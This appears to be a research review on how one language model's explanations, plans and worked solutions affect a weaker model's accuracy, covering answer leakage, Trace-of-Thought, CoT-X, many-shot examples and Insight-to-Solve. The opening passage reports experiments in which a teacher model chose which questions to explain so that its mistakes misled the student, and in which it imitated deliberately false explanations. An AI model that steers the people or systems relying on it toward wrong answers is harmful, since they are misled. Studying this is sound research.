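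The teacher wrote these explanations as usual, without being told to deceive the student. It did harm only by choosing to explain the questions on which its unintended mistakes would lead the student to change a correct answer to a wrong one. When it explained every question, the order of the questions no longer mattered, and the student scored 62.5%, almost the same as with a helpful teacher.

False explanations did less damage. The researchers edited human explanations to make them plausible but untrue, and the teacher imitated them. For a question about picking strawberries with back pain, for example, the edited explanation was that strawberries grow high up on a tree. At a 60% budget, the student scored 68.7%, compared with 71.2% with honest explanations and 58.5% unaided. Many of the teacher's explanations remained useful despite the false examples, so this is weak evidence of what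 a teacher that lied consistently could do.

Irrelevant reasoning also easily derails newer models, and a model's ability is a poor predictor of whether it will recover. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested fifteen open-weight reasoning models on mathematics questions that all of them normally solved every time. It interrupted each model's reasoning with a passage the same model had written about a different question. On average, the models still answered correctly 74.9% of the time. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of them on ordinary mathematics tests, did so only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights, one of the weakest, did so 98.4% of the time.

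### Teaching or giving the answer away

Answer leakage occurs when an explanation gives the student the answer to copy. Saha and colleagues checked up to 100 explanations by hand to make sure that none stated the answer outright, but an explanation can also give the answer away by ruling out the other options. The CommonsenseQA example in their prompt asks what a person might see at the scene of a brutal killing, and its explanation argues against pleasure, being imprisoned, a feeling of guilt and cake, which leaves "bloody mess". Even on GSM8K, the first step can be most of the work. If a problem asks how many clips Natalia sold in total after selling 48 in April and half as many in May, a student who is told that she sold 24 in May only has to add the two numbers.

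The CommonsenseQA explanations come from the ECQA collection. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) warns that they may leak some answers despite the care that went into them. Human raters in that study judged that 52% of the human-written explanations in an older collection, CoS-E, leaked the answer.

To find where a teacher's text starts to help, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, cut the reasoning of three teachers into ten parts and showed four weaker students the first part, then the first two, and so on. In one condition the student had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first. On AIME questions, the students scored 16 to 46% alone and the teachers 70 to 84%. With the complete text, the students came within 0.2 points of their teachers on average.

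When the students had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers on AIME came at or after the point where the text gave the answer, which is copying. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point, which looks much more like teaching. But the 88% figure overstates teaching, because it includes questions the students could have solved alone, and because they had another chance to be right each time the text grew longer.

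Copying explains less on other tests. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, 64% of first correct answers came before the answer appeared even when students had to answer immediately, probably because they already knew many of the facts. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers have many parts, students had seen an average of 83% of the parts when they first got a puzzle right if they had to answer immediately, and 38% if they could keep reasoning.

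Li and Goyal tested each student model only on questions it had answered correctly at most once in eight attempts, and gave it the first 20 to 80% of the reasoning of a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1. On mathematics questions that were hard for all ten students, no student solved more than 9.2%. On their own sets of hard questions, students solved 26.7% on average, but 18.6% of the reasoning excerpts already contained the correct answer. Students sometimes rejected a correct answer they had been given. Results on programming questions were higher, up to 47%, but most of that guidance contained the answers.

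The two studies are consistent if an opening mainly helps with problems the student can almost solve alone. A student that fails a problem in almost every attempt rarely finishes it, even when a better model has started it correctly.

### Plans without solutions

The teacher can also leave all the calculation to the student. In *Trace-of-Thought Prompting*, McDonald and Emami (2024) asked a teacher to break each question into simple instructions and told it, "Do not solve the problem." For the question about Natalia's clips, the teacher's plan is to identify April's sales, calculate May's as half of that and add the two. The student receives the question and the plan and does the arithmetic.

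They tested six students on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from a set of computer-generated mathematics problems (also called MATH, but not the competition set of that name). The table shows each student's best score across three ordinary prompts and its score with a plan, in per cent.

| Student | GSM8K, no plan | GSM8K, GPT-4's plan | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B's plan | MATH, no plan | MATH, GPT-4's plan |
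|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.5 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 30.0 | 55.0 | 43.0 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.0 | 88.0 | 63.5 | 35.5 | 41.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.5 | 86.5 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| WizardMath 7B | 82.5 | 81.5 | 70.5 | 44.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 83.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

McDonald and Emami report a 113% gain for Llama 2 on GSM8K, which is 26.5 points from a low starting score. This closes 37% of its gap to GPT-4, while Llama 3 gains 15 points and closes two-thirds of its gap.

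The most important control in the table uses Llama 3 as both teacher and student. Llama 3 scored 63.5% with its own plans, worse than with no plan, and 88.0% with GPT-4's. In one of its plans, for a problem about a file download that has to restart from the beginning, Llama 3 instructed the student to work out the time for the remaining 60% instead of for the whole file.

On the harder MATH questions, none of the gains was statistically significant. A good plan was enough when only arithmetic remained, but Llama 2 could not carry out the steps of a harder problem, however well GPT-4 had listed them. Student models also made mistakes on easy plans. For example, when told to multiply a runner's daily distance by the number of days, Zephyr used nine days for someone who ran three times a week.

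Some of the gain on GSM8K may still come from leakage. McDonald and Emami excluded results where the teacher had passed on the final answer, but they did not systematically count how often plans contained solutions.

### One model reasons and another answers

*CoT-X* (2025) passes on the conclusion as well as the reasoning. A "thinking" model reasons about a question, Qwen3-32B shortens the reasoning to between 64 and 1,024 tokens, and an "answering" model reads the short version and picks an option. The test used 7,501 five-option questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. Four DeepSeek-R1 models (1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and four Qwen3 models (1.7, 8, 14 and 32 billion) each took both roles, which makes 64 pairs.

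Pairs of thinking and answering models did best when both came from the same family. When the families differed, Qwen3 models gained more from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than DeepSeek-R1 models gained from Qwen3's. Larger thinking models helped most answering models more, and a 32-billion-weight thinking model paired with a 7- or 14-billion-weight answering model kept much of the accuracy of two 32-billion-weight models. The smallest answering models depended most on the quality and format of the text they received.

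*CoT-X* attributes the family advantage to compatible ways of writing and reading reasoning. That is possible, but the matrix shows each model's accuracy, not how much the reasoning improved it, so the value of the text can't be separated from the ability of the reader. Qwen3-8B beat the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model by more than 40 points when each worked alone, and the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model scored 13.9%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The results may be weaker when DeepSeek-R1 models read Qwen3's reasoning only because those models are bad at the exam. DeepSeek also made its models of these sizes by fine-tuning earlier Qwen models, so the two families are closely related.

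The summary also leaks answers by design. At 64 tokens, it keeps the conclusion and the main evidence, while the comparison method keeps the first 64 tokens of the reasoning, which rarely include a conclusion. Average accuracy was 52% with the summary and 37% with the cut-off text. Much of that difference may come from giving the answering model the thinking model's conclusion.

The method also doesn't save money on a question that comes up only once, because the large model has usually written out its reasoning and reached an answer before the small model starts. The small model then only has to pick the letter of the matching answer choice. The method saves money only when many requests reuse the same reasoning.

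When a developer wants to pass reasoning on, the most accurate model may be a poor choice of teacher. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models openings of various lengths from the reasoning of twelve larger ones, on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. They used only questions that all twelve had answered correctly, so the teachers differed in how they wrote and not in whether they were right. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve overall, at 81%, but ranked eleventh by how well the small models did with its reasoning. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B ranked second, though it was eighth in accuracy, at 58%.

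The order stayed much the same when the researchers left out every opening that already contained the answer. GPT-OSS-120B writes fairly short reasoning with little repetition, and Roytburg and colleagues suspect that concise models skip steps a weaker model needs.

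## Whether a stronger author writes better examples

Instead of explaining each new question, a teacher can give the student worked examples on other questions. To test whether a stronger model writes better examples, researchers have several models, including the student, write solutions to the same example questions, then give each set to the student. In these studies, students usually did about as well with their own examples as with a stronger model's, and sometimes much better.

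### Five models and their medical explanations

*Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared examples written by six authors, using medical exam questions. The six were human experts and five models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, Mistral-7B, Microsoft's Phi3-mini (3.8 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A 2024 revision added the newer models, but all five are far behind current ones.

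Each author explained the answers to example questions from the training data, and the student's prompt included five of these questions, with explanations and answers, before each new question. Every author had the correct answers, so a stronger model's only possible advantage was in explaining them better. The table gives each student's accuracy in per cent, with a row for each student and a column for each author. Bold marks a student's score with its own explanations. The first column of scores is for examples with questions and answers but no explanations.

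| Student | No explanations | Human experts | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Mistral-7B | Phi3-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.4 | 27.3 | **30.6** | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 | 18.1 |
| Llama2-13B | 31.1 | 31.4 | 32.2 | **35.5** | 34.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.8 | 38.2 | 40.8 | 41.1 | **44.2** | 40.7 | 43.1 |
| Phi3-mini | 49.5 | 53.3 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 54.4 | **57.1** | 57.7 |
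| GPT-3.5 | 41.1 | 55.6 | 51.2 | 56.9 | 53.5 | 57.1 | **57.5** |

Four of the five students scored highest with their own explanations, while Phi3-mini did slightly better with GPT-3.5's (57.7% against 57.1%). But the best other author's explanations came within 0.4 points of the student's own for three students, and within 1.1 for Mistral-7B. These gaps are probably noise, since rewording the request for explanations changed GPT-3.5's scores by 1.5 to 2.5 points in a separate test. These results are good evidence that GPT-3.5's explanations were no better than the students' own, but weak evidence that they were worse.

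The explanations clearly harmed only Llama2-7B, whose accuracy fell from 28.4% without them to 18.1% with GPT-3.5's and 18.7% with Phi3-mini's. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so these lower scores suggest that the explanations disrupted the model's answers, perhaps by leading it to generate text that never settled on an option. Llama2-7B also had very little medical knowledge to begin with.

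Weak authors lowered scores more consistently. The other four students scored 3 to 8 points lower with Llama2-7B's explanations than with their own. The author's ability seems to have mattered only up to about the student's own level.

GPT-3.5's score as a student without explanations is 41.1% in this table, but Zhao and colleagues report 52.1% elsewhere for the MedQA exam. Its scores with human explanations and with its own are the same in both places. With the higher figure, its gain from its own explanations would be about 5 points instead of 16.

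### Matching the student's training text

Zhao and colleagues explain the pattern with the encoding specificity hypothesis, which the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson proposed in the 1970s. It holds that people recall something more easily when the circumstances resemble those in which they learned it. Similarly, if a language model's training text contained a passage C followed by a question x and its answer y, putting C before x in a prompt should make y more likely. By extension, worked examples should help most when they read like the reasoning in the student's training text. Hardly anyone can search a commercial model's training text, so the researchers use the student's own explanations as a sample of what it learned.

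They measured how closely an author's explanations resembled the student's with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual version of the score is

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{L}{m}, \quad R = \frac{L}{n}$$

"The patient has a fever" and "the patient has no fever" share four of five words in order, so precision, recall and F-score are all 0.8. The score therefore measures overlap in wording and hardly reflects meaning.

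Models' explanations resembled each other more than they resembled the human ones. On a second medical exam, GPT-3.5's explanations overlapped with the human experts' by only about 15% on average. Students were more accurate with explanations that overlapped more with their own, though this link was weaker for Llama2-7B. That fits the hypothesis, but there were only six authors, so each student contributes at most six points to the correlation, and the human explanations differ from the models' in much more than wording.

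A better test of whether content matters used wrong answers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 random wrong answers to the example questions, had it explain them, and used those explanations as its examples. Its accuracy on MedQA was 59.4%, compared with 59.6% when it had explained the correct answers, and the differences on the two other tests were also below one point. The wrong explanations did almost no harm, like the random labels that Min and colleagues tried. Some of the printed samples even pair a question with an explanation of something else. For example, a question about a marathon runner's rib pain appears next to an explanation of which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy. If the mix-up was in the prompts as well as the printed samples, the examples hardly worked by teaching medicine.

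How a researcher asks for explanations can matter more than which model writes them. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (2023) tested ChatGPT's explanations on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. When ChatGPT had a few human explanations to imitate, its explanations beat the human ones by at least 3.6% for two students, Mistral and Zephyr. Without human explanations to imitate, it wrote explanations that made four of five students do worse than they did with no explanations. Human raters mostly preferred ChatGPT's explanations to those written by people, so their preferences were a poor guide to what helps a model.

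### Training the teacher on the student's explanations

If similar wording is the cause, making a teacher write more like the student should help. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a method they call Teach-Back. The student explains 500 training questions with known answers, and the researchers fine-tune the teacher on those explanations with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The fine-tuned teacher then explains the example questions, and its explanations go into the student's prompt.

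Teach-Back helps the student only through the prompt, leaving its weights unchanged, but it does train the teacher's weights, so it requires a teacher whose weights the user can train. The researchers used it only with teachers of 7 billion weights or fewer.

Phi3-mini scored 59.3% with explanations from a Mistral-7B trained this way, compared with 54.4% with explanations from the original Mistral-7B. GPT-3.5, a much larger model, also scored about 5 points higher with the trained Mistral-7B's explanations than with human ones. Llama2-7B was a worse teacher even after training, and some of its students did no better than with human examples.

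These gains are large enough to take seriously, but the hypothesis does not fully explain them. Phi3-mini did 2 points better with the trained Mistral-7B's explanations than with its own, and GPT-3.5 did about 4 points better, even though no explanations could resemble a student's more closely than its own. Training also gave the teacher 500 more medical questions with correct answers, which may have improved its explanations in ways unrelated to style. Fine-tuning the same teacher on a different model's explanations would separate the two effects.

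### Up to 128 worked solutions

Explanations of exam answers are a few sentences long, and five of them may be too few to teach a procedure. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used prompts with 16 to 128 full worked solutions. Its reasoning tasks were GSM8K, competition problems from the harder MATH set (sorted by topic), and questions about detective novels. It tested four ordinary models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama 3.3 70B, and four reasoning models: two sizes of Qwen3, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

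Adding examples steadily improved the ordinary models on simple classification. On reasoning tasks their results were erratic, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama sometimes got worse. The reasoning models mostly improved. When the number of examples increased from 16 to 128, Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose from 66.2% to 73.1%, while it wrote 24% less private reasoning. With private reasoning switched off, it scored only 65.8% with 128 examples.

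These first results used the solutions that came with the datasets. To compare models as authors of examples, the researchers sampled ten solutions per example question from each model. For the Qwen2.5 models, they built one set with correct final answers and one with wrong ones. The Qwen3 models were rarely wrong, so the researchers used their first solution to each question, whether or not it was correct. Weaker students also received solutions by a 14-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5 or Qwen3.

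In the main comparison, students did better with their own solutions than with the dataset's or the stronger model's, even when their own had wrong final answers. The researchers then repeated the test with newly drawn examples in five random orders. The table gives the average accuracy in those repeat runs, in per cent.

| Student and topic | Author of the solutions | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 (Llama: 90) |
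|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | Dataset | 83.5 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 86.9 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 86.3 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 81.2 |
| | Qwen3-8B itself | 83.6 | 87.4 | 91.1 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | Dataset | 23.6 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 32.8 |
| | Stronger model | 33.5 | 34.3 | 35.6 | 33.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B itself, wrong answers | 35.6 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 36.1 |

The number-theory results are less one-sided than the main comparison. With 16 or 32 examples, Qwen3-8B did 2 to 3 points better with the stronger model's solutions than with its own. With its own solutions, it did better by about 3 points at 64 examples and 7 points at 128. A developer who wants a short prompt would choose the stronger model's solutions, at least on this topic.

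Llama's scores are more surprising because it did as well with its own wrong solutions as with the stronger model's correct ones. Both sets beat the dataset's solutions by about 10 points with up to 64 examples.

Chung and colleagues report that the advantage of a student's own solutions over the dataset's shrinks as models become more capable. This held in the geometry repeats, where Llama 3.1 8B gained 3 to 14 points from its own solutions and the stronger Qwen2.5-14B gained 1 to 3. The number-theory repeats showed the opposite, with Qwen3-14B gaining 3 to 4.5 points and Qwen3-8B gaining 0 to 3. The claim therefore holds better between weak and strong models than between neighbouring sizes of one family.

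### Whether the students follow the steps

The researchers also tested whether the reasoning in the examples mattered. They kept every question and final answer but replaced each solution with a copy of the first one, so only the first example had reasoning that matched its question. The table shows accuracy on geometry, in per cent.

| Student | Reasoning in the examples | 16 examples | 128 examples |
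|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Matches the question | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| | Copied from the first example | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Matches the question | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| | Copied from the first example | 67.0 | 70.6 |

The copied reasoning did no harm with 16 examples, but with 128 it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points and Qwen3-14B's by 2.5. Chung and colleagues conclude that models absorb procedures once they see enough of them. The losses are small, equal to 6 and 12 of the 479 geometry questions. Between 16 and 128 examples, Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points with proper reasoning and still gained 8.1 with the same irrelevant solution repeated 128 times. Qwen3-14B kept about half of its improvement. Something in a long prompt of questions and answers helps these models besides the procedures in it, which may be one reason why the author's skill matters so little.

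Similar questions did not help much either. For each test question, the researchers looked for the most similar example questions by turning each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. On BANKING77, which asks a model to sort bank customers' messages by purpose, similar examples beat dissimilar ones. On geometry, number theory and the detective novels, the most similar examples were worse than the least similar ones or than an unselected set. One test problem gives a right triangle with shorter sides 60 and 80 and asks for part of its longest side, 64. The search found a figure made of three right triangles with 60-degree angles, where the solution halves a length of 24 twice. Both problems are about right triangles, but the halving trick is useless for the first. (Similarity search does help in other settings, such as agents that reuse recorded runs.)

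The order of the examples made a difference as well. Across five random orders of the same examples, scores on classification tasks varied less as the number of examples grew, but scores on reasoning tasks varied more. To explain this, Chung and colleagues treat the examples as points on a path, where each point is the embedding e of a whole worked example, and measure how sharply the path turns at each one:

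$$\theta_i = \arccos\frac{(e_i - e_{i-1})\cdot(e_{i+1} - e_i)}{\lVert e_i - e_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1} - e_i\rVert}$$

The angle is zero when the next example continues in the same direction and 180 degrees when it doubles back. Accuracy tended to be lower for orders with more total turning (a correlation of −0.55). The researchers then built a smooth order and a jagged one from the same examples, keeping neighbouring examples similar in both. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-14B, the smooth order gave higher accuracy in all sixteen comparisons on number theory and geometry, by 0.2 to 7.7 points.

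Effects of that size are as large as most differences between authors. In the repeat runs, Llama's geometry scores with 32 dataset solutions had a standard deviation of 8 points across example orders. A study that compares two authors using a single order could easily report a difference that reshuffling the examples would reverse.

### When the content of an example counts

In the experiments so far, wrong explanations hardly hurt the students that read them, but the test questions needed different steps from the examples. *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used test questions that were nearly identical to the examples. A teacher wrote 256 solutions to each of 181 competition problems. A student read one solution at a time and solved three versions of the same problem with different numbers. The researchers scored each solution by how often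 the student got those versions right. For each problem, they picked the teacher's final answer whose solutions had the highest total score.

With GPT-4o teaching the smaller GPT-4o mini, this method picked the right answer for 96.7% of problems, compared with 91.7% for a simple majority vote among GPT-4o's answers. The method can only work if correct solutions teach better than wrong ones. In the programming examples, students copied a wrong formula from the teacher and failed, and copied a correct but slow method and wrote slow code. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the variants with the closest problems in the training set, unless those were very similar.

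The quality of a solution can also matter when the same model writes all the examples. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, note that a correct answer doesn't prove the reasoning is good, because a model may guess the answer and then write a plausible justification. They turned each of a model's solutions into a short program, put in the numbers from similar problems, and kept the solution only if the program still worked. On the hardest version of a set of altered GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.3% with the solutions that passed and 62.1% with solutions in the same format that were checked only for a correct answer. On ordinary GSM8K problems, the filter raised Llama 3 8B's score from 73.4% to 82.1%. Most of that gain made up for harm done by including the programs alongside the written steps, since Llama scored 81.9% with written steps alone, checked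 only for a correct answer.

Ye and colleagues also found that Llama 3 8B scored higher on mathematics with its own examples than with hand-written ones, but lower on questions about dates, where it scored 53.6% with its own examples and 73.2% with human ones. The human examples were about dates, while the model had written its own for a reading test on historical events. That difference in subject probably explains more of the loss than who wrote the examples.

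In the most extreme case, the example in the prompt is a solution to the test question itself. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, a paper mainly about training small models with guidance from a teacher. They gave Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights a correct solution to the question they were about to answer, written either by the same model in an earlier attempt or by Qwen3-32B. The table shows the 0.6-billion-weight model's accuracy, in per cent, on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

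| What the 0.6-billion-weight student read | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 63.8 | 78.5 |
| Its own correct solution | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-32B's correct solution | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Its own correct solution and a wrong one | 68.2 | 77.6 |
| The same two, summarised by Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 92.5 |

The author made no difference here, but it could hardly have made any. The solution contains the answer, so the student only has to copy it, and scores near 99% leave a better author no room to improve them. The researchers also kept only questions for which both authors had produced a correct solution within 60 tries. Qwen3-32B managed this on 459 of 500 MMLU questions and the small model on 381, with 364 in common. This selection dropped the 95 questions that only Qwen3-32B solved, which removed the stronger author's advantage of being able to solve more questions.

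Adding one wrong solution did far more harm than using a weaker author. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 30 points, even though the prompt labelled the solution as wrong and told the student not to imitate it. On questions that the student usually got right unaided, it scored 88.0% with both solutions and 94.6% with neither. Summaries recovered most of the lost accuracy, perhaps because they made it easier to see which answer belonged to which label. Wrong explanations were harmless in the medical test because they were for other questions and gave the student nothing to copy, whereas this wrong solution offered a rival answer to the same question.

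### Style, difficulty and strength

The simplest explanation for the strong showing of self-written examples is that their style is familiar. Early support came from perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here w_t is the t-th of T tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) found that lower-perplexity rewordings of a prompt tended to work better across tasks and model sizes.

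Familiar style cannot be the whole explanation. Qwen3-8B did better with 16 or 32 solutions by Qwen3-14B than with its own, although its own should have been more familiar regardless of the number. Wang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions still lost accuracy when DeepSeek-R1's solutions appeared in their prompts. *LittleLearner* (2026) reports a direct test of style on a model with 5 billion weights that learned from material controlled by school grade. The model received the same example questions with the steps written as bare equations, as full sentences or not at all. Its replies became longer or shorter to match, but none of the styles let it solve problems beyond fifth grade, and it got 5.9% of them right with the full sentences.

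Another explanation is that a strong author takes steps that are too large for the student. Chung and colleagues borrow the idea of a zone of proximal development from educational psychology, meaning the tasks a learner can do with help but not alone. *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives it an exact form:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\,x : F(y^{\varnothing}) < \tau,\; F(y^{c}) > \tau\,\}$$

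A question x is in the zone if the model's answer without demonstrations, y^∅, scores below a threshold τ and its answer with demonstrations c scores above it. Llama2-7B fits this account well, since its accuracy fell steadily as the explanations came from better models. But Mistral-7B, which scored only 3 points higher without explanations, gained 11 points from GPT-3.5's explanations. The medical explanations were also a few sentences long and had few steps to skip. Armandpour and colleagues suspect the same cause when the 32-billion-weight model's solutions do badly as training material for hard mathematics, but their evidence is four competition questions.

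The teachers may also have been too close in ability to their students for a fair test. This is a good objection to the Qwen3 comparison, because Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-8B on number theory by only 1 to 4 points with the dataset's solutions as examples, so it had little extra ability to pass on. The objection does not apply to Llama 3.1 8B, which trailed Qwen2.5-14B on geometry by 25 to 37 points and still did no better with a stronger model's solutions than with its own wrong ones. GPT-3.5 was also well ahead of the Llama 2 models. None of these studies paired a small student with one of the strongest current models, or chose example problems that the student could not solve itself, which is where a better author should matter most.

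The pattern is less clear for general advice. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) turned records of four models' reasoning into advice. A model gained 3.5 points on average from advice drawn from its own records and 1.3 from another model's, but these averages do not separate stronger sources from weaker ones. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that instructions by Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights improved many other models' results, while those by the 8-billion-weight version sometimes made them worse. The quality of the instructions was more closely related to how well the model that wrote them did the task than to that model's size.

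## Long solutions from a reasoning model

Reasoning models mostly improved when Chung and colleagues increased the number of short worked solutions in the prompt. Wang and colleagues used much longer examples, and every model they tested got worse. Each example was a DeepSeek-R1 reasoning trace, the full chain of thought that the model writes before it answers.

The traces came from OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of questions and solutions in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. For each test question, a search program used embeddings to find the closest match in the collection and placed it before the question. The student models were three sizes of Qwen3 and two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The tests were the 2025 AIME, which has 30 problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

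The losses on GPQA were 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three, much smaller than the 6 to 16% and up to 35% on AIME. Even the 32-billion-weight model got worse with each added example.

The losses of the two fine-tuned models are the most surprising. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the teacher, reports that DeepSeek trained models of this kind on 800,000 samples of R1's output, so these students had already been trained on the style of the examples. Wang and colleagues argue that if reading examples works like a step of gradient descent, R1's traces should act like a little more of the same training. The losses are only weak evidence against the gradient-descent account, whose best support comes from small models that solve regression problems. Fine-tuning also taught these students to write a trace for the question they were given, and it probably gave them little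 practice at reading a finished trace about a different question.

Part of the loss may come from a lack of space. The researchers capped the context at 32,000 tokens, and the AIME traces averaged 6,142 tokens, with the longest at 13,813. Three average traces leave under 14,000 tokens for the student's own reasoning and answer, and three traces near the maximum length would not fit. The researchers did not test how much this mattered, but they gave the risk that long contexts cause confusion as their reason for using a single example in later experiments. A lack of space cannot explain the losses with one example, which usually left plenty of room.

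### Copied steps and missed methods

Wang and colleagues describe two causes based on the students' written reasoning. In semantic misleading, the student treats a problem that only looks similar as the same problem and copies its steps. Their main example is an AIME problem that asks how many eight-digit numbers using each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The search program supplied a problem that also uses the digits 1 to 8 but asks for two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference. Its solution splits the digits into two groups with sums of around 18. The student copied this idea and stated that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18.

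That statement is true. A number is divisible by 11 if the sum of its digits in odd positions and the sum of its digits in even positions differ by a multiple of 11. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, and the only way to split them into two groups of four that meets this condition is 18 and 18. But the student skipped this argument and also ignored the second requirement, that the last digit be even. Forgetting that requirement gives a count of 4,608 instead of the correct 2,304. The example clearly shows copying, but the error came from what the student left out afterwards.

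The chemistry cases are clearer. One retrieved solution ranked compounds by how fast they react in one kind of substitution, and the test question also called for a ranking ("arrange the compounds in order"). The student carried over the approach of ranking by a single simple rule and stated that all deactivating groups on a benzene ring direct new groups to the same position, which is false for halogens.

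The other cause is strategy transfer failure, in which the example contains a useful method but the student fails to apply it. In another AIME problem, eight people choose seats in a row of sixteen chairs so that nobody has neighbours on both sides. The retrieved solution handled its own seating rule by listing every pair of neighbours (A–B, B–C and so on) and marking the forbidden patterns. The same approach would have worked here, because listing the neighbouring chairs shows that the rule forbids three occupied chairs in a row. The student skipped the list and assumed that no two people could sit next to each other, which is true of only 9 of the 2,907 valid arrangements.

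In one physics case, the student used only part of the example's method. The example computed how far an unstable particle travels by finding its lifetime at rest, multiplying by the factor γ (because time runs slower for a fast particle), and then multiplying by its speed. The test question needed the same three steps, but the student didn't multiply by γ, so its distance was too short by that factor.

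These are individual cases, and Wang and colleagues do not count how often each failure occurs or how many wrong answers it explains. The two failures also need opposite remedies, because a student that copies too much needs to see less of the example, while one that misses the method needs more help finding it.

### Removing the example before the answer

Because a set of examples D conditions both the student's reasoning z and its answer y, the simplest fix removes D from the answer step:

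$$p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

The student first reasons with the example in its prompt. A program then cuts the output where the reasoning ends, deletes the example, and prompts for an answer from the question and the reasoning alone. Wang and colleagues tested this two-step method on Qwen3-1.7B and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On both tests, it did better than the ordinary prompt with one example but worse than a prompt with no example. Since the answer step did not include the example, the remaining loss must come from the reasoning the student wrote while reading it.

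Their full method, Insight-to-Solve or I2S, therefore also keeps the worked solution away from the student while it reasons about the new question. It has three stages, and the student itself carries out all of them:

1. Compare. The student reads the example question and the new question and describes how they are alike and how they differ, without solving anything. It might note that both involve remainders but only the new one has a condition on even numbers.
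2. Extract. It reads the example's solution together with this comparison and lists the techniques that are likely to carry over. The instructions tell it to skip the rest and, again, not to solve the new question.
3. Solve. It works on the new question with the list of techniques in its prompt and the example's solution removed.

In symbols, with x_ex and z_ex for the example's question and reasoning, the student generates a comparison c, an analysis a and its own reasoning z:

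$$c \sim p(c \mid x, x_{\text{ex}}), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, z_{\text{ex}}), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, a)$$

The prompts the researchers printed are slightly looser than this. The solving prompt still contains the example's question and the comparison, but not the example's solution.

In one case, a student model had to find the probability of a measurement result in quantum mechanics. Without I2S, it took the square of an inner product as the probability. When given the advice I2S extracted, which listed the steps in order (normalise the state, find the eigenvector, project, square), it reached the right answer, 1/3.

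A longer version, I2S+, adds rounds of self-correction. In each round the student proposes possible errors and a check for each, picks the most promising check, and revises its reasoning.

### How much Insight-to-Solve adds

The best-known gain is for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose AIME score rose from 34.0% to 48.0% with I2S. o1-mini gained 2.7 points on AIME and 1.7 on GPQA. The table gives scores, in per cent, for the three open models that Wang and colleagues tested most fully. Self-Refine is an older method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer without an example. In "Majority of 3" and "Majority of 32", the model answers 3 or 32 times and its most common answer is scored.

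| Test and student | No example | Self-Refine | I2S | Majority of 3 | I2S+ | Majority of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, DeepSeek 7B | 42.0 | 45.3 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME, DeepSeek 14B | 50.0 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 34.7 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
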